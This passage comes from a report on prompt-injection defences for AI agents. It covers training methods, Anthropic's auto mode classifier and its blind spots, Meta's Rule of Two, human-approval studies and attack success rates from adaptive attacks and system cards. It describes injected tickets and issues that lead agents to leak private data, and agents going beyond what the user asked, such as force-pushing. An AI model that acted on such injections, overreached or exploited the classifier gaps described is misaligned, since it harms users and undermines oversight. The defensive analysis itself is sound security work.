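SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, also trains the model against bad answers. Each training example contains a planted instruction, a good answer to the real instruction and a bad answer to the planted one, and training makes the good answer more likely than the bad one. The researchers reported that this cut the success rates of the injections they tried to below 10%, including some more sophisticated than any in the training data. Meta SecAlign, released in 2025, applies an improved version to Meta's open Llama models and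 gives untrusted data its own message type. Its developers trained it on general instruction-following examples but reported that its resistance to injections carried over to tool calls and web browsing.

Code guarantees that untrusted text goes in the data part of the prompt, separate from the instructions, but only training keeps the model from obeying any instructions that text contains.

### Adversarial training of deployed models

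Attackers can study a finished model and look for wordings that its training didn't cover. In adversarial training, the developer searches for such wordings first and trains the model on them.

In a 2025 report, Google DeepMind described training Gemini to resist indirect prompt injections. Its researchers gave Gemini tools and private data, then used automated attacks that adapted to each version of the model. They trained Gemini on the injections these attacks produced, teaching it to carry on with the user's request. They reported that Gemini 2.5 became harder to attack without losing general ability, but still recommended combining the training with other defences.

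OpenAI has since automated the attacker's side on a much larger scale by training a model called GPT-Red to attack a varied collection of defending models. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training its products. It reports that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier.

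In a direct injection, the attacker types into the conversation. The lethal trifecta involves indirect injections, which arrive in a web page, an email or a ticket. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones. OpenAI's headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the model would protect a mailbox.

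### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic trains its models to resist injections too, but auto mode adds controls outside the agent's own model. It runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and handles a tool call as follows:

1. Code applies any fixed rules that the user or company has written, which can block an action, allow it or require approval. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any command.
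2. Code lets through most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. An action classifier judges almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. In its first stage, it answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it wants to block, it looks at the same information again and reasons before it decides.
4. If the classifier allows the action, Claude Code runs it. A separate probe scans the result for injections before Claude reads it. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but leaves the text in place.
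5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The second stage exists because the first one is too cautious. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, but the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% for synthetic attempts to send data out and from 6.6% to 17% for 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

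In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push. Judging what the user wanted was supposed to be a model's main advantage over a fixed rule. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

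### A classifier that doesn't read the web page

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Claude Code removes the results of those calls, so text from a hostile web page can't reach the classifier directly. Claude Code also removes Claude's comments, because a deceived agent's comments might otherwise include arguments that the user had already approved the action.

In the GitHub demonstration, the classifier would have received the user's request to look at the open issues, followed by a call to publish the user's salary in a pull request. Even without receiving the hostile issue, it would probably have blocked the call, because the user had not asked for it.

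Some outside text can still reach the classifier, such as a stranger's email that the user has pasted into a request. According to Anthropic, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for the agent that often sits in the project folder. If the user downloaded the project, someone else may have written that file. Anthropic doesn't let a project's own settings files change the classifier's rules, because a downloaded project could use them to grant itself permissions.

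Without tool results, the classifier also lacks useful facts. If Claude cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the number in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this loss to make the classifier more resistant to injection, and fills some of the gaps with code. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and gives the classifier the result.

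The same gap would matter at the support desk. Suppose the company put a classifier of this design in front of its agent, and a hostile ticket led the agent to look up Tom's order and send the details to Maya. The classifier would receive a call to look up an order and a call to send a reply, the same calls every legitimate ticket produces. It wouldn't receive the lookup result, which shows whose order it was. Source labels that name the customer would catch this case. The company could also let the classifier read account records, but would have to leave out any field that customers can write in.

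### Rules that the classifier must never waive

The classifier applies three kinds of rules, all written in ordinary English. Soft denials block dangerous actions such as force-pushing, unless an allow rule makes an exception or the user specifically requests the action. Hard denials apply even if the user asks for the action, and the built-in one forbids data exfiltration. To send sensitive data to an outside service, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

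A second model, the classifier, still enforces the hard denials, and it can misjudge whether a particular command counts as exfiltration. Anthropic tells companies to put anything that must never happen in a separate list of denied actions, which code checks before the classifier runs. A company can also accidentally remove the built-in rule on exfiltration by writing its own list of hard denials without the placeholder that keeps the defaults.

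The classifier also relies on the user to say which outside services are trustworthy. By default, it trusts only the working folder and the project's existing remote repositories. In the requests that Claude Code sends it, the classifier can't read the output of a command that checks whether a repository is public. It treats a repository as private unless the address or something else it can read, such as a user's message, indicates otherwise. It still blocks secrets and personal data from going into a private repository, but it could let confidential work into a public one that it mistook for private.

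### Unattended runs and helper agents

The return to manual approval after repeated blocks works only if someone is there to answer, and programmers also run Claude Code unattended, for example overnight. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. This is convenient when the classifier wrongly blocks harmless work, but it also gives a deceived agent more chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

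Claude can hand part of a job to a helper agent, which treats Claude's request as if it came from the user. Without another check, any task handed over by a deceived Claude would look authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, then each action the helper takes. It also reviews the finished work, in case the helper read something hostile along the way. This final review can only add a warning to the helper's report, which Claude still reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved a similar problem for CaMeL by never showing untrusted data to the model that chooses the actions.

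### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026. The general release followed on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At first, Anthropic recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and in later versions it was the default on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

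Anthropic based the August decision partly on tests in which no injection succeeded and the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Its staff were also using auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that "we’ve pretty much mitigated every attack". The company's documentation is more cautious, stating that auto mode does not guarantee safety and recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

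The extension beyond programming brings in more of the trifecta's typical data, such as email and personal accounts. Claude in Chrome, which operates a web browser for the user, already had auto mode as the default in one version of its side panel. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode. They include external actions that are fairly easy to specify, such as making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. The list also forbids "completing instructions from emails or web content". To obey that rule, Claude has to know where an instruction came from, and prompt injection obscures this.

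### The capabilities that remain

Most of these methods are meant to weaken the untrusted content condition by making hostile text less likely to influence the agent. The classifier mainly restricts external action.

| Method | Condition it weakens | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking in the prompt | Untrusted content | The agent's model |
| Instruction hierarchy | Untrusted content | The agent's model |
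| StruQ and SecAlign | Untrusted content | Code separates the text, and the model has to ignore instructions in it |
| Adversarial training | Untrusted content | The agent's model |
| Injection probe | Untrusted content | The probe adds a warning, and the agent's model decides what to do |
| Action classifier | Mainly external action | A second model |

None of these controls removes a capability from the agent. Once an attacker fools the model, marking and training provide no further protection, and the agent can still read the private data and use a tool to send it.

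Auto mode's classifier does better because it can still block the call at that point. It also avoids part of Willison's objection to AI-based defences, since it normally doesn't read the hostile text. But the attacker may not need to mislead the classifier, because a fooled agent can propose an action that looks like ordinary work. The classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions even when no attacker was trying to get past it.

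Some companies that use auto mode add their own restrictions. Vorwerck (2026) describes three of these restrictions in *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, which chose satisfied customers as examples. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings. Gusto, a business software company, sends its agents' MCP calls through a proxy that limits what their tools can do. One Gusto engineer also checks each call by hand when he works on production systems.

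At Garner Health, the engineering manager Evan Magnussen told auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. His agents mostly write code, so he can do without those messages. If the support company adopted his rule, an employee would have to send every reply.

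## Allowing two conditions and asking a person before the third

Garner Health's rule makes a person responsible for messages that leave the company. Meta turned this idea into a general design rule in October 2025. Its Agents Rule of Two lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] the agent can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally.

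An agent may combine no more than two of the three conditions in one session without supervision from a person or another reliable check. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty context window, which holds the text the model can draw on. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

A refund tool would probably meet conditions B and C, because it accesses a payment system and changes that system's state. The rule therefore covers an agent that reads tickets and pays refunds, even if it never reads a customer's records.

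### The rule's origin in Chromium

Meta took the name and part of the idea from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *The Rule Of 2* in *Chromium Docs*, which Willison (2025) dates to 2019, tells programmers not to combine all three of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a programming mistake can let hostile input corrupt the program's memory. When Chromium's developers looked at 130 public critical-severity bugs in March 2019, all but about five obviously involved memory corruption.

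Chromium's security team generally refuses new code that combines all three, and its rule has no exception for human approval. The programmer has to use a safer language, run the code in a sandbox or prove cryptographically that the input comes from a trusted company. Another option is to have a low-privilege process convert a complicated file into a very simple format before a privileged process reads it. Similarly, the support desk's quarantined model reduces a ticket to one of eight categories.

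A browser programmer can keep both the hostile input and the high privilege by rewriting the code in a safe language such as Rust, and users won't notice any loss. Agent developers can't do the same because nobody has built a model that is immune to injection. They have to remove a property instead, and removing any of them limits what the agent can do. Meta uses human approval to restore some of that ability.

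### The support desk with two properties

The support desk's agent has all three properties. The company could limit it to two of them in three ways, which resemble the versions that passed Bernstein's check.

An agent with A and B can read tickets and look up accounts. It can find Maya's late order, work out what went wrong and draft a full reply, but it can't send it, change the order or pay a refund. Meta also puts an agent in this group if it can send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

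An agent with A and C reads tickets and sends replies without access to any account. It can explain the returns policy or tell a customer how to reset a password, at any hour and without an employee, but it can't tell Maya where her parcel is. If an attacker fools it, it has no customer records to leak.

An agent with B and C works on accounts but reads nothing that customers have written. It could warn customers about late deliveries or refund orders that the warehouse has marked as returned. Meta's example is a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems and reads only material that its developers have filtered by author. The support company could likewise let its agent take written requests from employees.

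The company could run all three of these as separate agents, as long as no ticket text reaches the one that works on accounts and acts without approval. Employees would then have to check only the drafts about customers' accounts.

Meta adds that an agent can sometimes safely change which properties it has during a session. It might start with web access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. For example, a support agent could read a ticket and check the delivery firm's website. Code would then cut off its network access and give it access to the customer's account. The order matters because an attack has to get from untrusted input to private data and then to an external action.

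This safeguard still depends on the employee who checks the drafts. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### 1,053 people and one dangerous command

Anthropic reported a test of this weakness in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

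The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Anthropic also found that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Those six were only about one in twenty of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If both had checked every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. A person asked to approve every step is therefore a weak backup for a classifier, at least for commands like these.

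The study has several limits:

- Anthropic published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result.
- The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have clicked faster than they would at work. On the other hand, knowing about the evaluation may have made some of them more careful.
- Anthropic doesn't say whether chance decided when each tester met the command. If it didn't, the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the testers or their sessions.
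- The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. In Anthropic's earlier test on real cases of overreach, the classifier missed 17%.

None of this is likely to close a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison, who distrusts AI-based defences, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

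Data from real use points in the same direction but is weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

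Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands that an attentive user would approve too, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but they could hardly do so without reading it. The same people therefore seem to read some requests properly and approve others without much attention.

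### Independent research on approval

Other researchers have also found that attention fades. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers suspect that the last one is too low. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

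Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Practitioners therefore seem to reserve their attention for requests that look consequential, which helps only if the approval prompt shows the consequences.

Asking a person for approval does not always prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Public reports over-represent spectacular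 failures, so these counts don't measure how often approval works.

Asking people fewer questions doesn't by itself improve their answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

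- People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.
- When a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, people blocked 53.9%.
- People who first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data saw 10.9 prompts on average. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided on everything.

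The standing rules failed because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The simulated day was short, supervising the agent was the participants' only job, and the prompts described each action in plain language. There was no attacker, and some of the overreach was arguably welcome. For instance, when the agent asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of those who decided on every action agreed.

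### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better permission prompt leads to better decisions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains the prohibited rows.

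They recruited 80 volunteers and gave each one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
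| The same facts, with the combined effect in a plain statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the plain statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether the user had allowed this.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The plain statement may have helped further, but with only 20 people per group the result is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. The plain statement made no difference to the number of mistakes when the violation depended on several linked steps.

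Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a study where every other request was malicious. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, as they would be at a support desk. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, also found that many were easy to deceive through a compromised agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and facts that are easy to check.

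Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that produced the plain statements. It tracks which data went into each file, much as source labels do, and compares a proposed action with the user's instructions. When they let it block actions without asking anyone, the number of one agent's malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Attacks adapted to the software raised the number of unsafe runs to 12. The tasks were simulated and the software could observe everything the agent did, but the results suggest that code should block the unsafe actions it can recognize and leave the cases it can't settle to people.

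### Placing the approvals in a workflow

Approval is most useful just before an irreversible step. Zhong and colleagues built a file system on this principle. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, so the agent doesn't need permission for each one. Only access to sensitive files needs approval in advance, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted their users less.

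At the support desk, a change of delivery address can stay pending until the parcel leaves, so an employee can review several changes together. An email can't be recalled, and money paid to a thief is hard to recover. The company should therefore require an employee's approval before the agent sends a message or pays a refund, but not before it reads a ticket, looks up an order or revises a draft.

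Careful checking still takes time. If the agent drafted 400 account replies a day and an employee spent 33 seconds on each, the median time with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, the checks would take about 3.7 hours. The harness could reduce this by sending a reply without a check if it contained only the recipient's own data and went to the address from her login. If that left 40 replies to check, such as those that offered a discount or went to a new address, the employee would need 22 minutes.

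Such a check in code could count as Meta's other "reliable means of validation". Meta still prefers ordinary software guardrails and human approval for this purpose, and says it is researching supervision by a second model.

The employee's screen should show who will receive the message and whose data it contains. An employee can spot the problem in "This reply goes to Maya and contains Tom's address" but not in "Send reply to ticket 4127?" Code has to fill in these facts from the actual tool call and the source labels, because a deceived agent could describe its own action as harmless. If the agent changes the message after the employee approves it, the approval should lapse.

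The company could also ask an employee to approve the agent's plan, since people seem to read plans more closely than single commands. But the agent may read a hostile ticket after the employee approves it. In that case, the approval protects the customer only if code restricts the agent to the approved steps and checks the inputs it gives each step.

Finally, the company can measure how well its employees check drafts. It could occasionally plant a draft that would send one invented customer's data to another and record who stops it. If most of these drafts get through, the agent has all three of Meta's properties and almost no supervision.

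## Does a low attack rate count as removing a condition?

A classifier will miss some thefts, as will employees who check drafts, but it might one day miss so few that they hardly matter. When Anthropic published its August 2026 results for auto mode, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'" (Willison, 2026). An agent in auto mode can still have private data, untrusted content and external action. Shihipar's remark therefore holds only if a user whose agent almost never falls for an attack is about as safe as one whose agent lacks one of these three conditions.

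### The 99% argument

Willison had rejected this idea in September 2025, in response to an article in The Economist. The article compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who overbuilt because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. It criticized AI developers for treating each weakness as an error that more training would fix, instead of planning for failures. Willison mostly agreed, but not about security, where he considers 99% "a failing grade".

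His reason is that an attacker will look for the 1% of attacks that get through. Faulty iron turns up more or less at random, so an engineer can estimate how much a bridge contains and add enough spare strength. But attackers choose what they send, and one who finds a wording that reliably fools a model can use it on every target, no matter how many other wordings have failed.

Repetition also helps an attacker who learns nothing from failure. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

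| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A thousand tries is not many, because anyone can write to the support desk, and a hostile passage on a popular web page could reach a thousand agents with no further work by the attacker.

The reply to Willison is that controls written in code also fail. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found that Salesforce's list of trusted image sources included a domain whose registration had expired. They registered it and received data about sales leads through it. Few companies have a perfect egress rule, so comparing a model with one is unrealistic.

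Models have also become better at resisting injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said in July that Opus 5's resistance to injection excited him more than any of its test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the success rate of an attack falls from 1% to 0.01%, the number of independent tries an attacker needs for an even chance of success rises from about 70 to about 7,000. The support company would probably notice 7,000 hostile tickets, and it could block a sender after ten.

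But blocking senders doesn't help much against attackers who practise elsewhere. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code, test an attack in private until it works and then use it once. The support company's agent is harder to practise on because its prompt and tools are not public, though an attacker could build an approximate copy. A failure in code is also easier to repair than one in a model. After Salesforce corrected its list, attackers could no longer use that domain. A developer who trains a model against one hostile wording can't tell which other wordings still work.

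### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against a determined attacker, using methods adapted to each defence. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attack software run with little computing power. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a text, observes how the defence responds, revises the text and tries again. Nasr and colleagues automated this in three ways. One used the model's gradients to choose better words, another trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding its successes, and the third had a language model write variations of the most promising attempts. They also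 held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Some of the defences target jailbreaks, but most target prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
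| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate channels | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect injections with a second model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections with a second model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
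| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences in the first row, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. All three figures came from AgentDojo, the benchmark that the developers of CaMeL and FIDES also used. A developer who relied on these figures would have expected almost complete protection.

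People did even better than the automated search. They beat every defence they faced, and when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a selection of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. The participants were scored as a group, so a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. This is reasonable because real attackers also share what works.

The results also weaken The Economist's case for redundancy. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 0.01% if their errors were independent. But an attacker can adjust one text until it passes both. Nasr and colleagues tested several detectors in combination, and their attacks still got past the detectors and the model. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, but only as one part of a defence.

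These attackers had large computing resources, and in the detector tests they could see the detector's confidence score for each attempt. A real attacker may lack these advantages. The aim was to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how much effort it would take.

The study also came before auto mode and the current models. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI and Google have since described training their own models this way, so those models may resist attacks better than StruQ did. The study shows that a low success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of safety, but it can't show how a 2026 model would do against the same attackers.

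### Attack rates in system cards

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, in which the attacker had up to 15 attempts. Schneier reproduces most of these figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds the figure for Opus 4.8.

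| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. According to The Decoder, the card also reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios.

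Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, whose September *System Card* (2026) reports results about as good as Opus 5's, or better, on every injection test in the card. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, nearly matched the larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. This matters to the support company because a desk that handles thousands of tickets might well choose a cheap model.

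OpenAI and Google publish less than Anthropic. In a comparison of the companies' safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had tested injections in four settings and reported how success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had one score, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection figure for its Gemini 3 models. The 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a competitor's card, and there is no equivalent figure from Google for comparing Gemini with the models in the table.

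Older cards show that attacks succeed more often when the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula above, which assumes independent attempts, gives 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where the single-attempt rate is 3.1%, the formula gives 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate is 20.0%.

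The likely explanation is that attempts succeed quickly in some scenarios and always fail in others, so the total rises more slowly than it would if every attempt had the same chance. The formula therefore overstates the average effect of repeated attempts. But the average doesn't matter to an attacker, who can abandon a scenario where the model resists and move to one where it is weaker.

The attack success rate also depends on the setting, so a model that resists every attack in one setting can still be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported, in an article on Opus 4.6's model card, that attacks on the model failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

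The companies don't always claim that a low attack success rate is enough. Anthropic once reported a 1% success rate for an attacker who combined several known techniques, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as still a meaningful risk. The companies and Willison therefore disagree less about whether blocking 99% of attacks is enough than about whether blocking 99.9% or 99.99% would be.

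### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic based its largest claim on a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm wrote 72 scenarios with indirect injections and did not share them with Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times against the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have caused irreversible harm to the user, such as data theft, financial fraud or credential phishing.

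| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

Auto-review is the Codex setting that Anthropic compared with auto mode. The percentages fit 720 runs for each model, since 42 successes in 720 runs is 5.83% and 137 is 19.03%. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If each Claude model also had 720 runs, an average of 0.09% over the three models would be 2 successes in 2,160 runs. Because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, the zero is good evidence of their own resistance but hardly shows how well the auto mode classifier works.

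A run of zeros also leaves some room for a higher rate. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. But the attempts consist of ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way, only the 72 scenarios count as independent, and the bound rises to about 4%. The right figure is probably somewhere between. At a true rate of 0.4%, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success. Seeing no successes in the test would not be very surprising whether the true rate was 0.4% or one in a million.

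Neither bound covers new kinds of attack, because both assume that future attacks will resemble the 72. Trajectory Labs optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, but reported results only for other models. An attacker targeting Opus 5 users would tune attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode on, much as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 defences.

The comparison with OpenAI's model is also uncertain. One might expect attacks developed on one Claude model to work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes the zero more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained its newer models on the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Both products used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, so the complete products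 may do better than these figures suggest.

Willison responded to the test by asking for more independent confirmation. He had made a similar judgement in June about 6,000 failed attempts in a public challenge. Willison (2026) accepted that the companies' training seemed to make injections much harder, but still advised against any system in which one success could do irreversible damage. If all 6,000 attempts had been independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.05%. As he points out, those failures don't guarantee that someone with a better method would also fail.

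### Two tests with much higher rates

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It then shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo withheld a second set of attacks for the next round.

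On that second set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The gain on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic had fixed more than the examples it was shown. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, but an attacker would also design attacks to find failures.

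A stress test by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich produced a far worse result without any attacker. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes the test, called AmPermBench. The researchers took four routine jobs, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of each request, for a total of 128 scenarios. The versions differed in how precise they were, how much they could affect and how risky they were.

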